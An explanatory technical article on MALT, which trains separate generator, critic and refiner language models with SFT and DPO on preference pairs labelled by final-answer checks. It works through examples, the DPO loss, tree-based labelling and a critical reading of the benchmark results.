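# Separate Generator and Verifier Models Trained on Automatically Labelled Preference Data

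## What are generator, verifier and refiner models, and where do their labels come from?

Developers can divide the work of answering a mathematics problem among several language models, for example in three roles. A *generator* writes a first answer, a *verifier* assesses it, and a *refiner* reads the question, the answer and the assessment and writes a revised answer. Each role needs its own training examples, and ready-made ones are scarce. Textbooks, for instance, contain many worked solutions but few critiques of a language model's mistakes. Some training pipelines therefore have the models write many candidate examples and use a program to mark the good ones. The program usually only compares the final answer with the correct one in an *answer key*. It gives the output a *final-answer label* of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, regardless of the reasoning.

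### One problem, three models

*MALT* (Motwani, Smith et al., 2024) trains all three models on such labels and includes a problem that makes their roles easy to see. Billy buys a 12-pack of soda and wants to give each of his siblings the same number of cans. He has 2 sisters and twice as many brothers as sisters. That makes 4 brothers and 6 siblings in total, so each sibling gets 2 cans.

The generator's solution went wrong in the middle. It let *x* stand for the number of siblings, then used *x* as the number of sisters and set *x* + 2*x* equal to 12, the number of sodas. That gave *x* = 4, "4 siblings", and a final answer of 3 cans each.

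The verifier here is a language model prompted to write a critique. Before training, it accepted the count of 4 siblings, repeated the division of 12 by 4, declared the answer correct and added "Well done!" After training, it counted 2 sisters and 4 brothers from the question and recommended changing the answer to 2. The refiner then receives the critique as input. With the second critique, it only has to carry over the corrected count, whereas with the first it would have to find the error unaided, even though the critique called the answer correct.

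### How examples change a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Sampling* means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the text ends. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and higher settings give more variety. Motwani and colleagues used 0.3. Sampling several times from the same input produces *sibling outputs*, such as five critiques of one answer. Some siblings will be better than others, and the training data is made from them.

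The simplest use of them is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains a model to imitate chosen outputs. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where *x* is the input, *y* the example output, *y_t* its *t*-th token, and π_θ the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, gives to that token after the ones before it. Lowering this loss makes every token of the example more probable. SFT learns only from outputs worth copying, and the failures go to waste.

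A *preference pair* puts the failures to use. It consists of two outputs for the same input, with one marked as better. A real pair from the refiner's training data concerns Marco, who has 500 trading cards, a quarter of them duplicates, and trades a fifth of the duplicates for new cards. The first answer was already right: 125 duplicates, 25 traded, 25 new cards. One refiner output kept the 25. Its sibling also computed 25, then added it to 125, subtracted it again, and finished at 125. The program marked the first as better because the answer key has 25. The pair therefore teaches the refiner to leave a correct answer alone, a lesson that no one had to write down. (The better output also works out that Marco has 100 duplicates left, which the problem does not ask for. The label is the same with or without that line.)

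The standard way to train on pairs is *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high rewards. DPO replaces both stages with one loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma(z)\right], \qquad z = \beta\,\bigl(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\bigr), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

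Here *y_w* is the better output and *y_l* the worse. The reference model π_ref is a fixed copy, normally of the model produced by SFT. The fraction therefore measures how much more or less probable an output *y* has become since DPO began. Its logarithm, Δ(*y*), is positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen. The margin *z* measures how far training has favoured the better output over the worse. The constant β scales the margin and sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the model ranks the pair correctly. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of that number, and the expectation averages it over all pairs.

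At the start the two models are identical, so the margin is 0, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the better output and halves that of the worse one, the margin becomes 0.2 × (ln 2 + ln 2), or about 0.28, with β at 0.2, the value in MALT. The loss drops to about 0.56. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even while both outputs become less probable, as long as the worse one's probability falls by a larger factor.

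Motwani and colleagues print this formula without the logarithm in front of σ. This is most likely a slip, since Rafailov is one of their co-authors, they cite the original for the method, and *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss with the logarithm. The omission matters because, with the logarithm, the update from each pair is proportional to σ(−*z*), where *z* is the margin, so it is largest for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. Without the logarithm, the update is proportional to σ(*z*)(1 − σ(*z*)), which approaches zero for those pairs. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the σ(−*z*) weighting can make a language model degenerate.

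Their derivation also explains why both outputs must share an input. The reward that a model implicitly assigns to an output contains a term that sums over every possible output for the input *x*. Nobody can compute this sum in practice, but subtracting one output's reward from another's cancels it only if both outputs are for the same *x*. Each training pair for a critic must therefore consist of two critiques of the same answer.

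### A separate verifier, and a warning

Rafailov and colleagues had human preferences in mind as the source of the pairs. The practice of labelling by final answer is older than DPO, and a good place to see it in its plain form is Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The team, at OpenAI, paid contractors to write 8,500 grade-school problems, the dataset now known as GSM8K, each needing two to eight steps of arithmetic. About 7,500 of them served for training, in three stages:

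1. Fine-tune a generator on the contractors' solutions for two epochs, that is, two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem from the generator, and label each one solely by whether it reaches the correct final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, for one epoch on those labelled solutions, to output the probability that a solution is correct.

Stage 2 is attractive because it turns about 7,500 stored answers into about 750,000 labelled solutions. There was no refiner. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions to a new problem, and a program returned the one with the highest verifier score. On the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. The verifier did not help on small training sets. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because a verifier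 trained on few problems learns the correct answers faster than it learns general properties of correct reasoning.

The 2021 team trained the generator and verifier as separate models because the generator's training had to stop early, while the verifier could train for longer. The team measured how often at least one of 100 samples was correct, and found that this figure peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. A generator that sees the same problems repeatedly becomes overconfident and its samples become more alike, but a verifier needs a variety of right and wrong solutions to learn from. According to the paper, the two models could "in principle" be combined. Motwani and colleagues argue for separation on another ground, that each model can specialise in a smaller task, but the 2021 results are not evidence for that claim.

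Cobbe and colleagues also warn that in practice "some solutions will reach the correct final answer using flawed reasoning." These solutions are *false positives*, meaning wrong work that the label accepts. In one of their printed examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution with the right final answer and a faulty explanation. The answer key counts that score as a mistake, even though the solution deserved it. But this is one hand-picked case, and they also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This suggested to them that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics and do not check the work thoroughly.

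### Scores and critiques

"Verifier" can mean either a *scoring verifier*, which returns a number, like the 2021 model, or a *critic*, which writes text, like the model that read Billy's problem. Ke and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms discriminative and generative verifiers, and note hybrids that write an explanation and also learn to predict a yes or no. They divide scoring verifiers into outcome reward models, which rate a whole solution, and process reward models, which rate each step.

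A score is enough to pick the best of 100 solutions, but it gives a refiner almost nothing to work with, because a number like 0.12 doesn't identify the error. For training, the more important difference between scoring verifiers and critics is how they use labels. A scoring verifier learns to predict the label itself, so the only concern is whether the label is right. A critic writes a paragraph, so a label of 1 or 0 can't be its target output. To train a critic, someone must write good critiques for it to imitate, or something must choose among the critiques it samples.

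*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used human ratings to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors rated sampled critiques, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT against that reward model. A program with an answer key can also choose between critiques, but only by checking the answer that follows each one.

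### Three sources of labels

Human labels can record many kinds of judgement. Contractors working with McAleese and colleagues rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it covered all the severe problems, whether it caught a particular known bug, whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, and how helpful it was overall. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark individual steps of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and trained on about 800,000 such marks across 75,000 solutions. Labellers for the main phase first had to agree with the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test.

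Human labelling is slow. The CriticGPT contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to write each critique themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of step-by-step marks on model solutions to very hard mathematics, took over 500 hours of labour, mostly from people with advanced graduate training in the subject. People also don't always agree. Raters of code critiques agreed less when they had no description of a known bug to go by, so McAleese and colleagues first paid contractors to plant bugs in the code and describe them, which gave the raters a small answer key.

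Labels from a stronger model cost far less than labels from people. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label on a summary cost 6 cents from an AI and 67 cents from a human, at the prices of the time. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), where the task was to spot hate speech in TikTok comments, paid about 8 cents per human label and a tenth of a cent per label from GPT-5.2. These figures don't transfer to mathematics, where an expert has to read a whole solution and a model has to write a long critique, but model labels are probably still cheaper there.

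Such a label records the stronger model's opinion, including its errors, and the method requires that a stronger model exists. *Critique-RL* (2025) criticizes earlier critic training because annotation by a stronger supervisor is expensive and hard to scale. An answer key can filter out some of the errors. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a strong model such as GPT-5 writes a justification and a 0 or 1 for every step, and the pipeline discards any solution where the model's verdict on the final answer disagrees with a rule-based check. This filter doesn't catch mistakes in the model's assessment of earlier steps if its verdict on the final answer is right.

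An answer key on its own is the least expensive source of labels. Lightman and colleagues point out that labelling solutions to competition problems by outcome needs no people, because a program can check the answers. The expenses are writing the problems, which happens once, and the computing time for the samples. Answer keys can be wrong, though Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of their problems contained serious errors. The method also requires a short, checkable answer, which proofs lack. This is one reason recent systems such as *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) have moved beyond final-answer rewards.

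The final-answer label is the easiest to produce and the least informative, since it records only whether the last line matched. Even for a single model, this is weak evidence about the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues describe a "difficult credit-assignment task", in which a verifier trained on outcomes must work out for itself where a wrong solution went wrong. With three models, the label checks the refiner's answer but is also used to train the verifier on its critique. Suppose the refiner reads a critique of Billy's answer and correctly finishes at 2. It may have followed a sound critique, or it may have ignored a useless one and counted the siblings again. The label is 1 in both cases and the pipeline credits the critique, so the verifier can be rewarded for a critique that didn't help.

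## How does a tree of sampled answers and critiques become training data?

MALT eases this credit problem by having the untrained refiner revise the same answer several times after reading the same critique. A program counts how many revisions are right, so a critique that preceded one lucky revision scores lower than one that usually leads to the correct answer.

Motwani and colleagues started with the same model for the generator, critic and refiner, and gave each role a different prompt. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The refiner's prompt for mathematics, for example, begins "You are an expert problem solver that refines math solutions based on feedback." The questions came from the training portions of three datasets: 7,470 from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH (competition problems) and 9,740 from CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions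 about everyday knowledge). Motwani and colleagues trained a separate generator, critic and refiner for each dataset.

### Growing and grading the tree

For each question, the pipeline does the following:

1. The generator writes *n* answers.
2. The critic writes *n* critiques of each answer, which makes *n*² critiques.
3. The refiner writes *n* revisions for each critique, which makes *n*³ revised answers.
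4. A program compares the final answer of each revision with the answer key and records a 1 or a 0.

The number *n* is the *branching factor*, and MALT sets it to 3. Each question therefore produces 3 answers, 9 critiques and 27 revisions, or 39 outputs. Each path from the question to a revision is a trajectory, so there are 27 trajectories per question. The three datasets produce about 960,000 outputs, and the program grades about 667,000 of them.

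The tree grows quickly with the branching factor *n*. A factor of 5 would require 155 outputs per question, and 10 would require 1,110. Motwani and colleagues argue that the branching adds little overhead, because a computer can draw samples from the same input in parallel. Parallel sampling shortens the wait, but the machine still has to generate every token. For pipelines with more than three stages, they suggest a selective search that expands only the promising branches.

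The grades then move back up the tree by averaging. Let *a_j* be the *j*-th answer, *c_jk* the *k*-th critique of that answer, and *r_jkl* the *l*-th revision written after that critique. Their *values* are

$$V(r_{jkl}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer matches the key} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

$$V(c_{jk}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} V(r_{jkl}), \qquad V(a_j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} V(c_{jk})$$

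A critique's value estimates the chance that the refiner will produce the correct answer when given that critique. An answer's value estimates the same chance before the critic has generated a critique. Both estimates are rough at *n* = 3. Since every critique has the same number of revisions, an answer's value equals the share of correct revisions among the nine below it.

MALT calls this step value iteration. In reinforcement learning, that name usually refers to an algorithm that takes the maximum over the available choices at each stage. MALT takes the average, so its values describe how well the untrained models do from a given point, not how well the best possible critic or refiner could do.

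Next, the program labels each answer or critique good if its value is above 0.5 and bad otherwise. With *n* = 3, a critique's value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a good critique has at least two correct revisions out of three. Any threshold between 1/3 and 2/3 would give critiques the same labels. A good answer has at least five correct revisions out of nine.

Motwani and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 as a compromise. A lower threshold would admit outputs that usually lead to wrong answers, while a higher one would keep only the outputs with the best records, leaving fewer examples to train on. They also offer a proof that training on labels made this way improves the pipeline on average, though the result depends on how accurate the labels are.

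Another plausible way to label an answer is to label its critiques first and take a majority vote, but this can give a different label from MALT's rule, which averages over all revisions. Suppose an answer has three critiques whose revisions score (1,1,0), (1,1,0) and (0,0,0). Two of the three critiques are good, so the vote would label the answer good. But only four of the nine revisions are correct, so its value is 4/9 and MALT labels it bad. Motwani and colleagues consider the average more principled, which seems right because the pipeline should finish with a correct answer as often as possible.

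### A tree for Billy's sodas

Billy's 12 sodas can show how the labels become pairs. Suppose the generator gives the wrong answer from before, 3 cans per sibling instead of 2, and the critic writes three critiques of it. C1 points out that Billy has 6 siblings but doesn't redo the division. C2 calls the answer correct. C3 counts the 6 siblings and also works out that each gets 2 cans. The refiner revises the answer three times after each critique. (These critiques and results are invented for illustration.)

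| Critique | Revised answers | Grades | Value | Label | Refiner pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: 6 siblings, no division | 2, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 2/3 | good | 2 |
| C2: "3 cans" is correct | 3, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | bad | 2 |
| C3: 6 siblings, 2 cans each | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | good | 0 |

The answer's value is the average of 2/3, 1/3 and 1, which is 2/3. Six of the nine revisions are correct, and the answer gets the label "good".

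For the critic, the program pairs every good critique with every bad critique of the same answer. Here that gives two pairs, in which C1 and C3 are each better than C2. C3 has a better record than C1, but the program doesn't pair them because both are above the threshold. The two pairs also count equally in training, even though the gap in value between C3 and C2 is twice the gap between C1 and C2. Motwani and colleagues mention that a reinforcement learning method called PPO could instead use the exact values as rewards, but this would take more computation.

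For the refiner, the program pairs correct revisions with incorrect ones written after the same critique:

- After C1, each of the two correct revisions forms a pair with the incorrect one, which makes two pairs.
- After C2, the single correct revision forms a pair with each of the two incorrect ones, which makes two more.
- After C3, all the revisions are correct. There is nothing to mark as worse, so there are no pairs.

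The total is four. In general, a critique with *s* correct revisions out of *n* yields *s*(*n* − *s*) refiner pairs, so *n* = 3 gives either 0 or 2.

The refiner pairs from C1 and C2 train different skills. The correct revisions after C1 complete a calculation that a sound critique left unfinished. After C2, the correct revision fixes a wrong answer even though the critique called it correct. A refiner needs both skills because the critic will sometimes be wrong at test time too.

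DPO requires both responses in a pair to share an input. A correct revision from C3 therefore can't be paired with an incorrect one from C2, because the refiner was reading different critiques when it wrote them. The refiner also had an easier task with C3, so its success there provides little evidence about how it should respond to C2.

*Stronger-MAS* (2025), a later paper on online reinforcement learning, addresses the same constraint. It trains teams of models, such as one that writes code and one that writes tests for it, with a version of GRPO, a method that scores each output relative to a group of alternatives. The comparison is fair only if every output in the group comes from the same prompt. In a multi-agent system, the prompt contains earlier messages from other models, so separate runs soon have different prompts. According to the paper, this leaves groups with only one output,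 so its method branches at each turn, as MALT does.

Some arithmetic shows how much branching helps in MALT's case. Twenty-seven separate runs of the pipeline would take 81 outputs and end in 27 revised answers. They would contain 27 comparable first answers, but each answer would have only one critique, and each critique only one revision. Unless two runs happened to produce identical text, there would be no pairs for the critic or the refiner. The tree also ends in 27 revised answers, takes 39 outputs, and provides three groups of comparable critiques and nine groups of comparable revisions:

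| Role | What the model reads | Outputs per question | Groups of siblings | Most pairs possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | question | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Critic | question and answer | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Refiner | question, answer and critique | 27 | 9 | 18 |

In Billy's tree, the generator's answer of 3 cans is wrong but still gets the label good, because Algorithm 1 in the paper compares only the revisions with the answer key, not the first answer. An answer is labelled good if the critic and refiner usually reach the correct result from it, which they can do by correcting it.

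One printed trajectory from CommonsenseQA shows such a correction. The question is what a field of pumps is churning oil out of, and the generator chose "service station". The critic noted that the question is about the source of the oil and recommended "ground", and the refiner changed the answer to match. If most revisions in a training tree corrected the answer this way, the generator's training set would include the wrong answer, "service station", as one to imitate. A correct answer can also be labelled bad if poor critiques lead the refiner to abandon it.

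This is defensible if the generator will always work with the other two models, because an answer that is wrong but easy to correct may be more useful to them than a muddled one. The standard is worse for a generator that will work alone. The problem is probably not very common in MALT's data, since the untrained critic and refiner together changed accuracy on MATH by only about two points. But that is a net change, so they could have corrected many wrong answers and spoiled nearly as many correct ones.

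### Which questions produce pairs

A question yields no pairs for any role if all 27 revisions are correct or all 27 are wrong, because every output in the tree then has the same label as its siblings. The preference data therefore comes entirely from questions that the untrained models solve only some of the time.

For SFT, a question the models always solve still supplies 3 good answers, 9 good critiques and 27 correct revisions to imitate, while a question they never solve supplies nothing. The hardest problems in the dataset therefore drop out of training altogether. This limits a pipeline that learns only from its own samples, because without a correct answer it has no success to imitate or prefer.

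Questions with mixed results can also leave one role without pairs. If every critique has exactly one correct revision out of three, the refiner gets 18 pairs, but the critic gets none because all the critiques are bad. If the revisions after each critique are either all correct or all wrong, the refiner gets no pairs, but the critic gets some as long as at least one answer has both good and bad critiques.

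The small size of the reported datasets suggests that unanimous results were very common. Motwani and colleagues obtained roughly 2,000 to 6,000 pairs, depending on the model and benchmark. MATH's 7,500 questions could have yielded up to 45,000 pairs for the critic and 135,000 for the refiner, so even 6,000 pairs would be about 13% of the critic's maximum and 4% of the refiner's.

If each revision on MATH had an independent 50% chance of being correct, which is close to the untrained model's accuracy, three quarters of the critiques would have both correct and incorrect revisions. That would give about 100,000 refiner pairs, but the actual number is far lower. Unless the team also dropped pairs for some other reason, the refiner's revisions for a given critique must usually have been all correct or all incorrect.

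The low sampling temperature of 0.3 probably reduced disagreement between samples, and so the number of preference pairs. Motwani and colleagues chose it because, in their qualitative judgement, the samples looked diverse enough and it seemed to prevent hallucinations. A higher temperature would likely have produced more pairs, but also more revisions that fail for uninteresting reasons, such as a garbled calculation.

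Other pipelines apply the same restriction deliberately. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains a single model to verify solutions with tools. To build its initial data, it samples eight solutions to each question and removes the questions where all eight are correct or all eight are incorrect.

The difficulty with hard questions also appears in reinforcement learning. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model writes or repairs code that a proof-checking program must accept. With a reward of 1 for accepted code and 0 for everything else, a group of attempts that all fail provides no learning signal. The paper's alternative reward ranks failed attempts by how many of the required conditions they satisfy. On code generation, the model trained with this reward reached 93.5%, against 71.0% with the binary reward. The difference was small on repairing existing annotations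 (76.7% against 75.2%).

MALT trains on fixed pairs instead of fresh attempts, so these figures don't apply to it directly. They do suggest that never-solved questions can be a serious loss when the task is hard. A proof checker allows partial credit for a failed program, based on how many conditions the program satisfies, but an answer key doesn't allow any for a wrong number.

### Training the three models

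All three models start with SFT, in which they imitate outputs with good labels. In Billy's tree, the generator would imitate the 3-can answer, the critic would imitate C1 and C3, and the refiner would imitate the six correct revisions. C3 therefore contributes to the refiner's training even though it yields no pair. One of these revisions is included even though it follows C2, the bad critique, because the refiner's data depends only on whether the revision is correct.

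The paper is inconsistent about the critic's data at this stage. Algorithm 1 uses every critique with a value above 0.5, as in the example, but the text describes a different selection of positive critiques. The difference could matter because the mix of critiques that confirm and correct answers affects what the critic learns to do by default. Motwani and colleagues wrote in an early version that they had released their training data and code, so it should be possible to check which rule they used.

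Algorithm 1 also omits a filter in its line for the generator, which passes all the answers to SFT, good and bad. This is presumably loose notation, because taken literally it would train the generator to imitate bad answers, and the labels would have no purpose.

DPO then trains the critic and refiner on their preference pairs, starting each from its SFT version, with β set to 0.2. Motwani and colleagues chose DPO over PPO because it is more stable and needs less computation when the data is collected in advance.

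The tree also provides pairs for training the generator with DPO, but Motwani and colleagues use only SFT for it. Adding DPO slightly lowered accuracy on MATH, from 52.25% to 51.25%. They think this is probably because Meta had already trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on very similar data, so another round led to overfitting.

That may be so, but a one-point drop is weak evidence of harm, because the SFT generator's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across test runs. The result is a fair reason to skip a training stage that brought no visible benefit, but it doesn't show that DPO is unsuitable for generators in general. Another possible explanation is that the generator's labels are the least direct of the three, because a critique and a revision come between its answer and the grade.

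MALT keeps training fairly light by using LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on, called an adapter, for each role. A language model consists largely of matrices of numbers. For a matrix *W*, LoRA learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and uses *W* + *BA* in its place. For illustration, a *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* with 8 columns and an *A* with 8 rows contain about 65,500 in total. The three roles can therefore share one copy of the 8-billion-parameter model and switch adapters, although they behave as three different models.

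SFT used a batch size of 8 and a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1, which the team chose to avoid overfitting. The number of epochs ranged from 1 to 10, depending on how much data each role had. SFT often ran until the loss stopped improving, but DPO sometimes stopped earlier. Motwani and colleagues left a wider search over these settings to future work because it would take too much compute, so it is unclear how sensitive the results are to them.

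MALT's only source of reward is the answer key, and its updates come from SFT and DPO. It has no process reward models or hand-designed scoring rubrics. A later survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), incorrectly states that each role in MALT has its own process reward model with such a rubric, and that the resulting scores feed into a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning update.

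MALT values intermediate outputs by counting correct revisions, and it trains no model to predict those values. The mistake is understandable, since a process reward model also rates intermediate steps. Zhang's figure of a 14.14% improvement comes from an early version of the paper. The version published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025 reports a 15.66% improvement on MATH over the untrained model.

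MALT builds the tree once, before any training, and uses it only to make data. On a new question, the trained models run in sequence, and the full system takes a majority vote over three such runs. Building the tree only once keeps the procedure simple, but the values describe the models as they were before training. C2 is labelled bad because the untrained refiner recovered from it in only one of three attempts. DPO then trains the refiner on such cases, using the correct revision after C2 as the better output. If the training works, the new refiner will recover from C2 more often, and the value of C2 could rise above 0.5, but the critic still trains on the old label. Motwani and colleagues ran only one round of this process. A second round would build new trees with the trained models and recompute every value, which would take roughly as much sampling as the first.

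## How much does this training improve answers, and which part is responsible?

After its single round of training, MALT answered 57.25% of test questions correctly on MATH, 90.50% on GSM8K and 81.50% on CommonsenseQA. The untrained Llama model, called once per question, scored 49.50%, 84.25% and 74.50%. Motwani and colleagues report these improvements as relative gains of 15.66%, 7.42% and 9.40%, which equal 7.75, 6.25 and 7 percentage points.

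In this comparison, the untrained model generates one answer, while MALT generates nine outputs across three passes and takes a vote. The paper also includes baselines that use voting, three roles, or both, which show how much of the gain could come from the extra outputs.

| System | Outputs per question | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 1 | 49.50 | 84.25 | 74.50 |
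| One untrained model, voting | 3 | 52.50 | 86.75 | 75.75 |
| One model after SFT, voting | 3 | 54.00 | 84.75 | 78.75 |
| Three untrained roles | 3 | 51.75 | 84.75 | 77.50 |
| Three untrained roles, voting | 9 | 53.50 | 87.00 | 79.00 |
| Three roles after SFT | 3 | 52.50 | 80.00 | 75.50 |
| Three roles after SFT, voting | 9 | 53.75 | 86.75 | 76.00 |
| MALT without voting | 3 | 52.25 | 83.50 | 77.50 |
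| MALT | 9 | 57.25 | 90.50 | 81.50 |

The models in the SFT rows were trained without DPO. Motwani and colleagues call them STaR baselines, after an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful solutions. MALT beats each benchmark's best baseline with voting by 3.25 points on MATH, 3.5 on GSM8K and 2.5 on CommonsenseQA.

Those leads are small for the size of the tests. To save computing time, the team used random subsets of the test questions and averaged four runs with different seeds. The paper doesn't give the subset size, but every Llama average is a multiple of 0.25, as four runs of 100 questions would produce. The standard deviations across runs are 1.48, 2.06 and 2.29 points for MALT, and 2.73, 4.00 and 2.55 for the best baselines.

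If each system answered 400 questions in total, and the systems answered different questions, the difference between two MATH scores would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. MALT's lead on MATH is slightly smaller than that. Its lead is about 1.6 standard errors on GSM8K and about 0.9 on CommonsenseQA. None of these leads is convincing by itself, but all three favour MALT. The true leads could also be larger, because luck probably raised the score of the best of several noisy baselines. The comparison would be more precise than this estimate if all the systems answered the same questions.

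### What voting contributes

Without voting, MALT scores 52.25% on MATH, 83.50% on GSM8K and 77.50% on CommonsenseQA. A single untrained model scores higher on GSM8K, at 84.25%. Training the three roles raised the accuracy of a single pass through them by 0.5 points on MATH, lowered it by 1.25 points on GSM8K and did not change it on CommonsenseQA.

The paper's theoretical argument is that the training raises the average chance that a single pass ends in a correct answer. The Llama result fits this argument poorly, because that chance hardly changed.

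The gain appears only with majority voting over three passes. Voting adds 5, 7 and 4 points to MALT, compared with 1.75, 2.25 and 1.5 to the untrained pipeline. It can correct a mistake that occurs in only one pass, but not one that occurs in all three. On GSM8K, if each MALT pass had an independent 83.5% chance of being right, at least two of the three would be right 92.7% of the time. MALT's actual score with voting is 90.5%. The same calculation gives 93.7% for the untrained pipeline, which actually scores 87.0%. The trained models therefore seem to repeat fewer of their mistakes across passes than the untrained models do. This fits the team's remark that MALT solves questions no baseline solves but suffers "occasional hallucinations" without voting.

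Like DPO, SFT alone can make mistakes more varied. Voting raised the SFT-only pipeline's accuracy on GSM8K by 6.75 points, from 80.00% to 86.75%, but this only brought it back to about the level of the untrained pipeline.

### The comparison at equal computing cost

Two of the paper's baselines generate nine outputs with untrained models. One is the untrained pipeline with voting, which MALT beats by 3.75, 3.5 and 2.5 points. The other is a debate in which three copies of the untrained model answer over three rounds and read one another's answers. Debate scores 52.00%, 86.75% and 71.25%. It is a weak baseline here, since it does worse on CommonsenseQA than a single call and worse on MATH than voting over three answers from one model.

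The paper omits a more obvious comparison, with one untrained model voting over nine outputs. Its results table describes the voting baselines as equal in inference compute, but the single-model baseline has only three outputs per question. Voting over those three added 3 points on MATH, 2.5 on GSM8K and 1.25 on CommonsenseQA.

Six more votes would probably help, though perhaps not much, because MALT's low sampling temperature makes the votes more alike. Until this is tested, it is unclear how much of MALT's lead over a single model comes from the extra outputs alone.

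A verifier can also score extra samples to choose an answer. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), the same untrained Llama generator got 44.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, with one sample at a temperature of 0.5. Without a refiner, a verifier trained with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised this to 54.0% by choosing among four samples, and to 57.0% by choosing among 64.

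### Which part of the training matters

The rows with nine outputs give a fairly clean comparison of the two training stages, because the roles and the number of votes stay the same. SFT raised the untrained pipeline's score by 0.25 points on MATH but lowered it by 0.25 on GSM8K and by 3 on CommonsenseQA. MALT, which adds DPO for the critic and refiner, scored 3.5, 3.75 and 5.5 points higher than the SFT pipeline on the same three benchmarks. So practically all of the measured benefit of training came with the preference pairs. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a model that imitates only successes can learn spurious patterns, and that contrasting successes with failures corrects this.

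The team also ran two sets of ablations, tests that change part of a system to see what that part contributes. In the first, they replaced one of the trained models with an untrained one. In the second, they removed one or two roles. All of these systems used three votes.

| Version of MALT | MATH | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.25 | 90.50 | 81.50 |
| Untrained generator | 54.25 | 87.00 | 78.75 |
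| Untrained critic | 54.50 | 85.75 | 76.75 |
| Untrained refiner | 55.25 | 86.25 | 75.50 |
| No refiner | 55.75 | 88.75 | 78.00 |
| No critic | 54.75 | 84.75 | 76.25 |
| Generator only | 54.00 | 84.75 | 78.75 |

Every change lowers every score, which Motwani and colleagues take as evidence that all three trained models are necessary. Replacing a trained model with an untrained one lowers scores by 2 to 6 points. Averaged over the benchmarks, the drop is about 4 points for the critic, 4 for the refiner and 3 for the generator. Given the noise, these differences are too small to rank the three roles.

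A comparison with the wholly untrained pipeline is harder to explain. That pipeline scored 87.00% on GSM8K and 79.00% on CommonsenseQA with voting, and no system with two trained models and one untrained model beats either figure. On these two benchmarks, then, training brought a benefit only when all three models were trained. The three might depend on one another, but the procedure did not train them to. For instance, the critic's labels came from revisions by the untrained refiner, so the trained critic should do well with that refiner. Yet the system with an untrained refiner scored below the untrained pipeline on both benchmarks, although it scored 1.75 points higher on MATH. Another possibility is that the full system's scores were somewhat lucky.

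Removing a role also removes its outputs, so the last three rows reflect both the loss of a skill and a smaller computing budget. In the row without a critic, the refiner also received an empty critique, an input unlike anything in its training, so its score probably understates what a refiner trained to work alone could do.

Without a refiner, the system can still correct answers because the critic often writes out the right one, as it did in the example of Billy's sodas. On GSM8K, adding the trained critic to the generator raises accuracy by 4 points, and adding the trained refiner raises it by another 1.75. Adding an untrained refiner instead lowers accuracy from 88.75% to 86.25%. On CommonsenseQA, adding only the critic or only the refiner to the generator slightly lowers its score, while adding both raises it by 2.75 points.

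The team also measured accuracy on MATH after each model in the pipeline, using GPT-4 to rate the outputs. Accuracy was 53.50% after the generator, 55.75% after the critic and 57.25% after the refiner. Together with the baseline table, these figures roughly break down the 7.75-point gain over a single call to an untrained model. Voting accounts for 3 points, training the generator for 1, the critic for 2.25 and the refiner for 1.5. The critic's and refiner's shares include the benefit of adding those roles at all, since even the untrained versions raised the voted score by a point.

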